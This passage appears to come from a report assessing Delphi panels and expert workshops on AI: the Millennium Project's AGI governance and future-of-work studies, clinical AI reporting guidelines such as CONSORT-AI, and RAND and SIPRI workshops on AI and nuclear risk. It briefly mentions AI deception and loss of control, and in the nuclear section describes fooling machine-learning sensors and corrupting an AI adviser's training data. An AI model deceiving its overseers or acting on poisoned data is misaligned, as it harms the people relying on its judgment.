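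Staff then condensed the comments for publication. That is reasonable with so much text, and the range of criticism they kept suggests they didn't try to suppress dissent. But the report doesn't show how many people held each view, so a remark thirty people made may get a single paragraph, the same as a remark one person made.

### A book, five scenarios and a panel of presidents

Glenn published the first two phases as a book in 2025, together with a scenario from the project's earlier work on employment. The third phase drew on both. Glenn, Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and Jose Cordeiro each wrote a scenario for it, and the five scenarios range from failure to success. All except Goertzel belonged to the project's AGI team. Such scenarios can test whether a governance model would keep working under pressure, but they don't include probabilities or add new expert judgments to the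 Delphi's.

The most visible result came through the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), which, by the project's account, asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI on the basis of the study. The Council is a group of former Assembly presidents and has no power over member states. Fourteen former presidents attended the meeting at which it adopted its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

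The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report on 28 May 2025. Of the nine members, five had already been involved in the study. Glenn and Todorova were on its team, and Russell, Tallinn and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the 55 leaders. The panel called for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, which would consider four further steps:

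- an observatory to track progress and warn governments
- an international system to certify secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention
- a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency

Most of the panel's recommendations resemble items in the Delphi, but this is weak evidence that the Delphi shaped them, because Glenn's February 2023 paper had already recommended a treaty, described licences with continuous audits, and imagined a UN agency for AGI. The clearest change is that the panel was more cautious about the agency, asking only for a study of whether it could work, whereas the Delphi had taken it for granted.

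The Council's panel submitted its report to the President of the General Assembly, and volunteers translated it into several languages. There is no sign yet that member states have acted on it. In January 2026, Glenn was still urging governments to start (Glenn, 2026, *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*). His slides for the Council that May (Glenn, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*) list the special session and the feasibility study among the steps for discussion, a year after the panel recommended them. The slides also divide AGI into stages. Some people say the early stage, matching humans on diverse cognitive tasks, has already arrived, while the later stage, AI that rewrites its own code and improves itself, could be two to five years away. The Delphi report defined AGI as able to edit its own code, so its ratings mostly concern the later stage. But the invitation's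 definition left that ability out, so panellists may have had either stage in mind.

The Council's panel is easy to confuse with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly itself created in August 2025. The latter has 40 experts serving three-year terms, according to AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also set up a yearly dialogue on AI governance that alternates between Geneva and New York. Member states had committed themselves to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, eight months before Glenn's panel reported, so its report did not prompt those commitments.

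Bengio sits on both panels and co-chairs the scientific one. In a message that Glenn put on his slides, Bengio wrote that the scientific panel had no working group on AGI, although one group covers misalignment and related safety issues. He said most members were more worried about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. They were willing to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. According to Bengio, the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry.

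## Expert panels and scenarios on work to 2050

Before the Millennium Project asked how to govern AGI, it spent about four years studying how AI and other new technologies would affect employment. In 2015 it ran a Real-Time Delphi on future unemployment. Jerome Glenn then wrote three scenarios that drew on the answers, workshops used the scenarios to propose actions, and five more panels rated the actions. On average, the 2015 panel estimated that 24% of the world could be unemployed by 2050 if social and economic systems stayed the same. Its estimate for 2020, the only one that can be checked so far, was much too high.

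### Four linked steps

| Step | Date | People | Countries | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Real-Time Delphi | 2015 | 298 | More than 45 | Estimates of unemployment, its causes and possible remedies |
| Scenarios | Draft of June 2016 | One author, with reviewers in three more Delphis | Not given | Three accounts of the world in 2050 |
| About 30 workshops | 2016 to 2018 | Not given | About 20 | More than 250 suggestions, condensed to 93 actions |
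| Five rating panels | 2018 | 121 on government, more than 150 on education | 43 and 40 | Scores for effectiveness and feasibility |

These figures come from the project's own documents, which disagree in places. The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a draft of the final report, credits more than 450 people with reviewing the scenarios, but elsewhere the 450 include those who answered the first Delphi. It also says that workshops were held in 18 countries but lists 19. China and India appear only among the countries where the project hoped to hold a workshop.

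The later workshops may have had little influence on the list of actions. The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology Scenarios, Workshops, and Strategies* (2017) reports that the project had already distilled more than 90 strategies by January 2017, about as many as the panels eventually rated. The Berlin workshop described in Daheim and Schoon's *The Future of Work 2050* (2017) took place six months later.

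### Unemployment by decade

The first Delphi asked what percentage of the world "could be unemployed" in each of four years. Panellists had to assume that political and economic systems would stay the same while technology and globalisation continued to advance. Daheim and Wintermann, in *2050*, report average answers of 11% for 2020, 16% for 2030, 20% for 2040 and 24% for 2050, compared with about 6% when the panel answered. The averages come from 279 responses, according to *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, a web summary of the result.

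Nearly all panellists expected unemployment to rise, but they disagreed about how much. For 2050, Europeans gave an average of 21% and North Americans 26%. Panellists with little forecasting experience averaged 21%, and those with more averaged 27%. Some expected 50% or even almost total unemployment. Daheim and Wintermann give no median, and a few high answers could have raised the mean. For example, if one panellist in ten had answered 80%, the mean would have been about 24% even if the others had averaged 18%.

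The word "could" makes the figure harder to interpret, because some panellists may have given a plausible worst case and others their best guess. The 24% also assumes that systems stay unchanged, so it describes what could happen if governments do not act.

The figure grew as it was restated. A heading in Daheim and Wintermann's report has unemployment rising *by* 24 percent or more, which would mean a rate of about 30% if it refers to percentage points. According to the final report's summary, "a growing body" of AI experts believe that, on the same assumptions, half the world could be unemployed by 2050, which is twice the panel's average.

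### The estimate for 2020

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that compiles the standard figures, put world unemployment at about 6.5% in 2020 and about 5% in 2024. The panel had said it could reach 11% in 2020, and even the 6.5% was due more to pandemic lockdowns than to machines. The panel's main assumption was that political and economic systems would stay the same, and they had changed little since 2015, so the assumption doesn't excuse the error. The panel did say only "could", but if that excuses the error, no outcome would count against any of its estimates, and they would be of little use to a planner.

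Panellists who claimed more expertise in AI and technology gave less accurate estimates, averaging 14% for 2020. Daheim and Wintermann had stressed that estimates rose with knowledge of forecasting and technology, which readers could easily take as a reason to believe the higher estimates.

Unemployment would have to roughly triple from its 2024 level to reach the panel's 16% by 2030, putting about 400 million more people out of work. Early research on generative AI found effects on some groups but nothing on that scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect on pay or hours in Danish records. Both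 studies cover much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they offer little evidence about the rest of the decade.

The final report has a good explanation for the early miss, which is that technology improves faster than people expect but takes longer to apply than seems reasonable. The unemployment rate may also understate the damage, because official statistics count anyone who did an hour's paid work in the week as employed. A dismissed clerk who now sells food on the street doesn't add to the rate.

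### Three accounts of 2050

The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016) was the draft that went to the workshops. Each scenario looks back from 2050 on a global workforce of 6 billion:

| Billions of people | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil | If Humans Were Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the informal economy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
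| Unemployed or in transition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In "It's Complicated", technology creates at least as much work as it destroys. Unions and some entrepreneurs promote machines that assist workers instead of replacing them, and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, becomes a large employer. Retraining helps until the mid-2030s, when AGI starts to learn new skills faster than people can. Most countries cannot afford a basic income until about then, when taxes on robots, carbon and financial transfers bring in money and automation lowers the cost of living. Some corporations outgrow government control. Migrants move to countries that pay a basic income reliably, which causes conflict with local people. Bioterrorists kill at least 25 million people over 20 years.

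In the "Political/Economic Turmoil" scenario, governments are too absorbed in short-term disputes to prepare. Robots and 3D printers make local production cheap, so Asia and Africa lose the advantage of low wages and their export income falls. The unemployed have no guaranteed income and buy less, which deepens the slump. National governments weaken, many countries accept martial law, and organised crime grows to more than 15% of the world economy. In 2035 one man kills over 125 million people with a synthetic biology attack.

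In "If Humans Were Free", governments plan ahead. AGI starts running infrastructure in the 2030s, which makes living cheaper. New revenue, 20% of it from closing tax havens and 11% from licences and taxes on robots, pays for a basic income. With their basic needs covered, most people work for themselves. Truck drivers, for example, buy shares in the driverless trucks that replace them and manage the schedules from home. Crime falls as incomes become secure and an international body prosecutes the biggest money launderers one by one.

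Even in the two milder scenarios, 17% of the workforce is unemployed or in transition, nearly three times the unemployment rate of 2015. Yet "It's Complicated" calls the old fears of mass unemployment unfounded.

### What the stories are for

A scenario describes how a particular future could develop from the present, without assigning it a probability. The Millennium Project (2015) quotes Glenn as explaining that the scenarios would show how different futures could emerge, so that countries could develop their own long-term strategies. The published report, The Millennium Project (2019), slightly blurs the difference between a scenario and a forecast by calling the scenario "It's Complicated" a "business-as-usual trend projection".

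Scenarios can't test a forecast either. The Delphi's 24% for 2050 falls between the 17% and 33% in the scenarios, but Glenn chose those numbers, so they don't support it. He also chose what each mechanism would do. In the first two scenarios, the unemployed have little money to spend, which slows automation and protects jobs in one but worsens the slump in the other.

Critics of scenarios worry that people find a detailed story more likely than a bare claim, although every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability,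 even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of coming true, and Glenn's scenarios have far more than ten.

Futurists reply that the stories are meant to show which decisions need to be made. Daheim and Wintermann argue that planners should consider several possible futures and ask which they want and how to bring it about. An unlikely story can still be useful if it reveals a choice that leaders would otherwise miss. Glenn's research for the third scenario did this when he concluded that no country had worked out when and how it could afford a basic income. The government panel later rated a proposal to produce projections of this.

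The three scenarios differ in luck as well as in what people decided, which weakens the reply. The third has cheap power from "low-energy nuclear reactions", a newer name for cold fusion, which most physicists doubt is possible, while the second has a lone terrorist who kills 125 million people. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the better outcome comes from good planning.

### The highest-rated actions

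Each panel scored its actions for effectiveness and for how feasible it would be to carry them out in time to matter by 2050. Three panels used a scale of 1 to 5, and the other two used 1 to 10 because participants had asked for a wider scale.

| Panel | Top action by effectiveness | Effectiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Set up an independent agency to forecast and assess technology | 7.12 of 10 | 6.51 of 10 |
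| Science and technology | Have science leaders explain current science and future technology to the public | 7.41 of 10 | 6.69 of 10 |
| Education | Teach more creativity, critical thinking, ethics and entrepreneurship | 4.18 of 5 | 3.26 of 5 |
| Business and labour | Find ways for firms and staff to create ethical, aesthetic and social value | 3.57 of 5 | 3.03 of 5 |
| Culture | Turn libraries, museums and similar buildings into creative community hubs | 3.69 of 5 | 3.51 of 5 |

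The panels gave high rankings to actions that would promote futurists' own work. The government panel's first choice was an "Agency for the Future". The education panel's second choice, with a score of 4.05, was for schools to teach the future as they teach history. The culture panel rated sending the study itself to cultural leaders as the most feasible of its 17 actions. These preferences may be sincere, but an organisation of futurists recruited the panels.

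Some of the actions also came directly from Glenn's scenarios. An online body called the International S&T Organization appears in all three, and two panels then rated a proposal to create it. The business panel gave its lowest effectiveness score, 2.64, to a "World Cyber Game" that helps people in the third scenario become self-employed.

They were also less supportive of the policies that scenario depends on. Just under 60% of the first Delphi's panel had called a basic income absolutely necessary or very important by 2050, but the business panel ranked it tenth of 19 for effectiveness, with a score of 3.37. The government panel ranked a robot tax last of 22, with a score of 5.84. Only 1.28 points separate that tax from the top-ranked action, a forecasting agency, and the tables give no measure of spread, so the order of the actions in the middle means little.

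The comments in the Millennium Project's *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions to address issues* (2018) are more useful than the scores. They include arguments for and against the forecasting agency. Supporters pointed to the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which has members from all parties and keeps working when governments change. Sceptics expected short-term politicians to ignore the agency and lobbyists to pressure it. International AI standards with a system to enforce them, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, scored 6.72 for effectiveness but 5.62 for feasibility. One comment was that such cooperation might take "a Hiroshima-scale AI disaster".

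### Use by governments

The project reports that it shared the results with government departments in more than 50 countries, but there is little public evidence that any government changed a policy because of them. The published report opens with praise from Eva Kaili, who then chaired the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, but her endorsement didn't commit the Parliament to anything. Finland's committee was already operating when the panel recommended an agency of that kind.

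Later uses were mostly educational or cultural. The Millennium Project's website has a notice of an art exhibition that used the scenarios. In June 2024 a workshop in Turku, Finland, returned to the future of work, with Glenn as keynote speaker. According to the preface to the workshop's report, *Deconstructing Paradoxes of Work through CLA* (Heinonen, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2024), the project's main interest had by then become the governance of AGI. The project's next scenarios, which run to 2035, are about AGI governance.

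## Delphi consensus behind guidelines for clinical AI

A journal may require a medical paper on an AI tool to follow a reporting guideline, which is a checklist of facts the paper has to state, approved by a Delphi panel. The checklist doesn't tell researchers how to run the study. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) counts 27 guidelines and checklists for AI in health research from 2020 to 2025. They are the clearest case of a Delphi on AI with binding use, though journals have been slow to enforce them. In May 2023, only two of 52 journals that had published recent trials of AI tools required the main guideline for such trials.

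### Facts that go missing

Before buying an AI tool reported to have helped doctors find more tumours, a hospital needs to know which version the trial tested, because the maker may have changed the software since. It also needs to know what kind of scans the tool received and what the doctors did with the results. If a radiologist checked every result, the trial measured the radiologist and the software together, and its findings don't apply to the software working alone.

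*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) reviewed 137 articles on chatbots that give health advice. In all but one (99.3%), the researchers tested a closed model and did not give enough information to identify it. If one of those chatbots gave dangerous advice, nobody can now tell whether its successor would do the same.

### How a checklist comes about

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) has set out since 1996 what reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, should include. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes how an international group extended CONSORT to trials of AI interventions. The same group wrote SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, the plans written before a trial begins.

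In May 2019 the organisers found 316 AI trials in an American registry, but only seven had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review and expert advice, and 26 of the items also suited trial protocols. For the Delphi survey, they then invited 169 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors, regulators, company staff and patients. In the first round, 103 people rated the importance of each item from 1 to 9, and 91 people answered the second round. Panellists also proposed 12 new items.

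In January 2020, 31 of the panellists met for two days in Birmingham. They reviewed the Delphi scores for each of the 41 items, discussed the item, and could reword it before voting anonymously on electronic pads. An item needed 80% of the vote to pass. Another 34 people then tried out the draft, and the organisers changed only its wording. The final guideline, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items to the older CONSORT checklist.

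Unlike in a classic Delphi, the survey results were only advisory. The 31 people at the meeting made the final decisions on a list that 103 people had helped to shape.

Later groups used much the same process for other kinds of study. DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of an AI tool in real patient care. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or the course of an illness. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of how often a tool diagnoses correctly. Two newer checklists cover generative AI: CHART, from *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), and *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026).

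| Guideline | Studies covered | People in the Delphi | People at the final meeting | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Trial protocols | 103, then 91 | 31 | 15 new items |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Trial reports | The same panel | The same 31 | 14 new items |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early clinical use | 123, then 138 | 16 | 17 items on AI, 10 general |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Prediction models | 170, then 200 | 28 | 27 items |
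| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | More than 240 | A meeting followed the Delphi | 18 new or modified items |
| CHART (2025) | Health advice from chatbots | 531 | 48, over three meetings | 12 items |
| REFINE (2026) | Language and other foundation models | 54, then the same 54 | No meeting; organisers and three panellists settled the wording | 44 items |

The thresholds differ as well. DECIDE-AI used 80% at its meeting, as CONSORT-AI had. TRIPOD+AI set 70% in the survey, and REFINE 75%.

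FUTURE-AI, which appeared in 2025, covers how people should build and run AI tools, so it is not a reporting guideline, as *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) points out. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) states that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on its six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and thirty best practices. It has more in common with the Delphi lists of ethics principles and, like them, is harder to enforce than a reporting guideline, because an editor can check whether a paper gives a version number more easily than whether a tool is fair.

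### One item from 77% to 97%

One item in CONSORT-AI tells authors to "describe how poor quality or unavailable input data were assessed and handled". If a patient moves during a heart tracing, for example, the software may be unable to read the signal.

How a study counts unreadable scans can greatly change its results. If a tool rejects 200 of 1,000 scans as unreadable and interprets 760 of the other 800 correctly, its makers could report 95% accuracy, although it interpreted only 76% of all the scans correctly.

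At the Birmingham meeting, 77% voted to include the item as first worded. If all 31 members voted, that was 24 votes, one short of the threshold. After a long discussion, the group reworded the item and agreed unanimously to vote again, and 97% then supported it. According to the published explanation, authors should report how much data was missing, whether they set a minimum standard, and what happened to patients whose data fell below it. They should report the same for the comparison group where relevant, since a blurred scan is also hard for a radiologist to read.

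The new wording satisfied the meeting's participants, but later readers had trouble applying it. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked published trials against the checklist and often disagreed about whether a passage answered this item or a neighbouring item about which data the trial would accept. The item also fits some tools badly. For example, software that assists an endoscopy may discard unusable images automatically, leaving little to describe. Even so, TRIPOD+AI and a later guideline for language models both contain an item on "poor quality or unavailable input data".

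TRIPOD+AI also had an item that narrowly missed the threshold. It asked authors to describe any involvement of patients and the public, and got 69% in the second round, when 70% was required. The organisers kept it for discussion at the final meeting, and it became item 19 of the checklist. Both groups made reasonable decisions and reported them openly. But neither paper describes a second vote on an item that had only just passed, so in practice the thresholds were easier to meet than they look.

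### Whether authors comply

In the main audit, Martindale and colleagues found 65 randomised trials of AI tools, all submitted after CONSORT-AI came out and published by September 2022. The median trial met 90% of the full checklist, which combines the 14 AI items with 37 general ones. On the AI items alone, the median was 86%, or 12 out of 14.

The items that authors missed include some of the most important:

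| What authors should report | Trials that complied |
|---|---|
| What the tool produces | 100% |
| How its output affected clinical decisions | 100% |
| Results of any analysis of errors, or why there was none | 77% |
| How they handled poor or missing data | 63% |
| Whether others can get access to the tool or its code | 42% |
| Which version of the algorithm they used | 20% |

The median overstates how well the trials followed the checklist, partly because it counts items that almost any author would report without being told to, such as what the tool produces. Four trials in five omitted the tool's version number, which takes only one line to report. The scoring was also lenient. The auditors counted items that did not apply as met, and they did not require the title or abstract to state the type of model, although the checklist does.

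The audit can't show how much of the compliance is due to the guideline, because it has no comparison with earlier trials. Only ten of the 65 papers reported using CONSORT-AI. Median compliance was 96% in those ten, against 84% in the 41 papers that mentioned no guideline, but careful authors are probably more likely to use a checklist. Trials in journals that required the older, general CONSORT also scored higher on the AI items (86% against 79%), although the general checklist doesn't contain those items. Stricter editing seems a better explanation for that difference than the checklist.

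Of the 52 journals, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology* required CONSORT-AI and one other recommended it. Both trials published in the journals that required it met every item, which is encouraging, but two trials are too few to be conclusive. Twenty-eight of the journals required the general CONSORT, so editors are willing to require a guideline once it is familiar. The World Health Organization and the American and British medical regulators have referred to CONSORT-AI, but this doesn't oblige anyone to comply with it.

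Even this limited enforcement goes further than anything that followed from the other Delphi studies of AI. The Millennium Project could only hope that governments would read its recommendations, whereas journal editors decide which papers to publish and can check an item in minutes. Martindale and colleagues suggest that journals' submission systems could automatically give authors the right checklist. Checking could also become easier. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) explores using language models to compare papers with CONSORT-AI.

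### Checklists that go out of date

The STARD-AI organisers published their plan, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, in June 2021, and the guideline appeared on 15 September 2025. ChatGPT was released between those dates. Mese and colleagues class STARD-AI among the guidelines whose development began before generative AI was widely used.

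Guidelines for studies of language models need items that the earlier panels had little reason to consider. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) explains that these models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Their training data is also so large that it may contain the test questions. A paper therefore has to give the exact prompts, the settings that control randomness and, if the model's owner can change it at any time, the date of the test.

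Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem by working quickly on *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They registered the project in May 2024 and published 19 items the following January, after a shortened Delphi. The group expects the printed checklist to go out of date, and an expert panel is to meet every three months to revise the online version. They accept that the haste may have narrowed the range of opinion behind the guideline. It also covers only models that handle text alone, although models that read images were already spreading when it was written. REFINE covers both, but its organisers plan to review it only every two years, which is slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

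In an early use of TRIPOD-LLM, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies in kidney medicine against the guideline and found that authors often left out details of their data and prompts and rarely shared code. Many of those studies probably began before the guideline existed, so the omissions are better evidence that it was needed than that researchers failed to follow it.

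Some gaps in the guidelines come from the search for consensus rather than from delay. The CONSORT-AI meeting left out systems that keep learning after release because medicine had no real examples yet. The DECIDE-AI group dropped both interpretability (whether people can understand why a tool gave its answer) and users' trust in the tool because there was no accepted way to measure either. Its organisers conceded that consensus tends to produce conservative guidelines.

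New checklists fill gaps but also add paperwork. Mese and colleagues recommend using two checklists to report a randomised trial of a language model, CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model. The two have 95 items in total, some of which overlap.

### Patients and poorer countries

Patients had a small part in TRIPOD+AI. Only three of the 200 people in its second round listed patient representation or engagement as a field of work. The organisers then added an unplanned online meeting with nine members of a patient and public group, two of whom joined the 28-person final meeting. Under the resulting item, authors should describe patient involvement "or state no involvement", so a team that consulted no patients can comply by saying so. TRIPOD-LLM kept the item but applies it only to studies that evaluate a model in a healthcare setting.

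The panellists' geographic spread is just as uneven. Of the 200 panellists for TRIPOD+AI, 179 came from Europe and North America, ten from Asia and one from Africa. Yet 37% of the trials that Martindale and colleagues found took place in China, and others took place in Rwanda and Malawi. Germany and the United States account for about half of the REFINE group. Of the group's members, 68% specialise in AI for radiology and similar fields.

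This matters less for a checklist than for a statement of values, since a version number means the same in Malawi as in London. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (2026) reports on a program for managing the blood thinner warfarin where resources are scarce. Its developers used DECIDE-AI without difficulty, even though the program follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. But circumstances affect which facts belong on the list, and a clinic with a tiny budget might have put cost first. DECIDE-AI's panel rated only two items low enough to drop after the first round, and both concerned health economics. Panellists considered cost a separate matter, and another guideline, CHEERS-AI, covers it.

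### Agreeing on what to report

A panel that tells authors to state an AI system's version number is setting a rule for its own profession, whereas a panel on catastrophic risk is estimating a probability. Agreement on reporting rules is useful in itself, because readers can compare trials only if authors report the same things. Editors and statisticians are also experts on what they need to judge a paper, but no one has comparable expertise on when AGI will arrive.

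The rules are easy to accept partly because they require so little. CONSORT-AI requires a company to state whether others can access its code, but not to share it. Authors can also leave out an analysis of errors if they justify its absence. All 39 of REFINE's original items passed in the first round, where votes to keep an item "with modification" counted as support. Such near-unanimity would be suspicious in a forecast, but it is less of a problem in a list of things to disclose.

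The guidelines rest on one factual assumption, that fuller reports lead to better decisions about patients. This is plausible, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the original CONSORT improved reports, but a vote can't establish that better reports improve decisions. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A trial can comply with every item and still have too few patients to show whether the AI tool works.

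## Expert workshops on AI and nuclear stability

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first or to fear that it will have to. It depends on the ability to retaliate. A state whose weapons would survive a surprise attack can wait in a crisis, and its rivals gain nothing by attacking.

Researchers have studied how AI might upset the nuclear balance mostly through workshops rather than questionnaires. Specialists in AI and nuclear weapons spend a day or two working through imagined crises, and the organisers write up the discussion. Participants in the two best-documented series largely agreed that AI could make nuclear war more likely, but disagreed about how. Neither series produced a probability estimate.

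### The RAND and SIPRI series

In 2017 RAND, where the Delphi method began, held three workshops on AI and nuclear risk in the years to 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) is a short paper based on them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) later held four workshops, three of them regional because it expected AI's effects to differ by region. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) combines the results of the SIPRI workshops.

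| Organiser | Place and date | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Santa Monica, May 2017 | 16 | Work out the weapons and uses of AI in four future conflicts |
| RAND | San Francisco, May 2017 | 19 | Debate missile tracking, AI advisers and lessons from arms control |
| RAND | Arlington, June 2017 | 15 | Say how policymakers should respond |
| SIPRI | Stockholm, May 2018 | Over 35 | Discuss Europe and North America |
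| SIPRI | Beijing, September 2018 | Over 35 | Discuss East Asia and build scenarios |
| SIPRI | Colombo, February 2019 | Over 30 | Discuss South Asia and build scenarios |
| SIPRI | New York, May 2019 | Over 25 | Compare regions and look for ways to build confidence |

RAND started from politics because it considered the future balance of power easier to predict than AI. In one of its four hypothetical conflicts, Russia gains a large lead in nuclear arms after a treaty collapses. In the others, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Each workshop's conclusions fed into the next, somewhat like the rounds of a Delphi study, but the mix of participants changed. AI specialists were the largest group in San Francisco, while the Arlington workshop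 included officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department.

Geist and Lohn don't name the speakers, but they sort opinion into three camps. "Complacents" think nuclear war is too complex, and data about it too scarce, for AI to change much. "Alarmists" think AI will expose weapons that are now safe, or will fail if anyone relies on it. "Subversionists" stress how easily an enemy could trick it. The labels are not neutral, since few people would call themselves complacent. Geist and Lohn don't report how many participants belonged to each camp. They admit that the AI engineers present probably cared more about safety than most of their colleagues, so Complacents may have been underrepresented at the workshops.

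SIPRI's findings are easier to trace. Many of its speakers turned their talks into signed essays, published in three volumes with 14, 13 and eight contributors. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The final report doesn't name people who spoke in open discussion, and usually attributes their opinions to "one Russian expert" or "a Pakistani workshop participant". Boulanin and colleagues combined the essays and discussions with their own research on eight nuclear-armed states and take sole responsibility for the conclusions.

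### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by moving missiles around on trucks and hiding them in submarines. An AI that combined satellite images, drone footage and other signals might find them. A country whose missiles could be found would fear losing them in a first strike, and might launch early in a crisis or build many more. Geist and Lohn argue that this can happen even if the AI doesn't work, because the country only has to believe that it might.

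Destroying mobile missile launchers would be hard because a truck can drive away while a warhead is in flight, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was at launch. RAND calculated that destroying one launcher from ten minutes away would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. An attacker would therefore have to station weapons near the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them and panic. Arms control could address this, since states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and could check that they did.

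Participants disagreed about whether AI could track missile launchers. In San Francisco, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, argued that most machine learning is inherently easy to fool, so states could always hide their launchers from it. The officials in Arlington didn't settle the matter, possibly because most of them didn't know the techniques for fooling machine learning. They said they would attack the sensors and communications that the AI depends on.

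Boulanin and colleagues report that naval specialists strongly doubt that large numbers of cheap underwater drones could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, because seawater distorts the signals that sensors need and there is so much of it to search. A more realistic danger is that drones could watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open sea. This would matter most to China, France, India and Britain, which have only a few missile submarines each.

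### False alarms and AI advisers

At SIPRI's workshops in Stockholm and New York, participants discussed a scenario in which an early-warning system that uses machine learning mistakenly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to decide what to do. A similar error occurred in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

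Some experts thought operators would trust the new system more than the old one because it makes fewer mistakes, and would stop checking it. A Russian expert replied that false alarms happen all the time and that nuclear powers don't launch on a warning from a single system. Others answered that a poorer or more frightened state might be less careful, or that automation would become too complex for anyone to tell a fault from an attack. The Russian expert's argument is good if the systems fail independently. But two systems trained on similar data could make the same mistake at the same time, which is why Boulanin and colleagues want states to use different sensors and algorithms, with trained people checking the results.

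RAND's participants also considered an AI that has no connection to the missiles but advises leaders on whether to escalate. Some wanted to keep such decisions strictly in human hands, and others called that unrealistic. Geist and Lohn had the impression that younger people were more comfortable with AI advice. The main worry was that an enemy might sabotage the adviser by corrupting its training data or by discovering a pattern of launches that it would classify as harmless.

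A reliable AI adviser could also make war less likely by reducing human error. One very optimistic proposal was to give the rival a copy, so that both sides would know what would provoke retaliation. The rival might then take every hostile step just short of that. Geist and Lohn thought an AI adviser could plausibly exist by 2040. Language models can already give fluent advice on a military crisis, but whether that advice can be trusted is still an open question.

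### Fear of falling behind

A state that expects its rivals to gain from AI may adopt the technology before it is safe. SIPRI's workshop participants generally agreed that nuclear powers should learn the technology's limits before adopting it. Those at RAND's agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), which covers the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, warns that fear of lagging behind could outweigh risks that all five acknowledge.

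States can also react before the technology exists. Participants in SIPRI's Asian workshops discussed whether China or India might give up their promises never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia had already moved back towards large missiles in fixed silos because it feared for its mobile missiles, and it would have to launch the silo missiles during an attack instead of waiting until the attack was over.

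The regional approach showed that a scenario can be plausible in one region and far-fetched in another. Participants thought that a misidentified drone could start an escalation between Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. They found this much less credible for India and Pakistan, which had few armed drones and had contained an exchange of air strikes in February 2019. The two countries later used drones heavily in their four-day conflict of May 2025, which ended without nuclear use.

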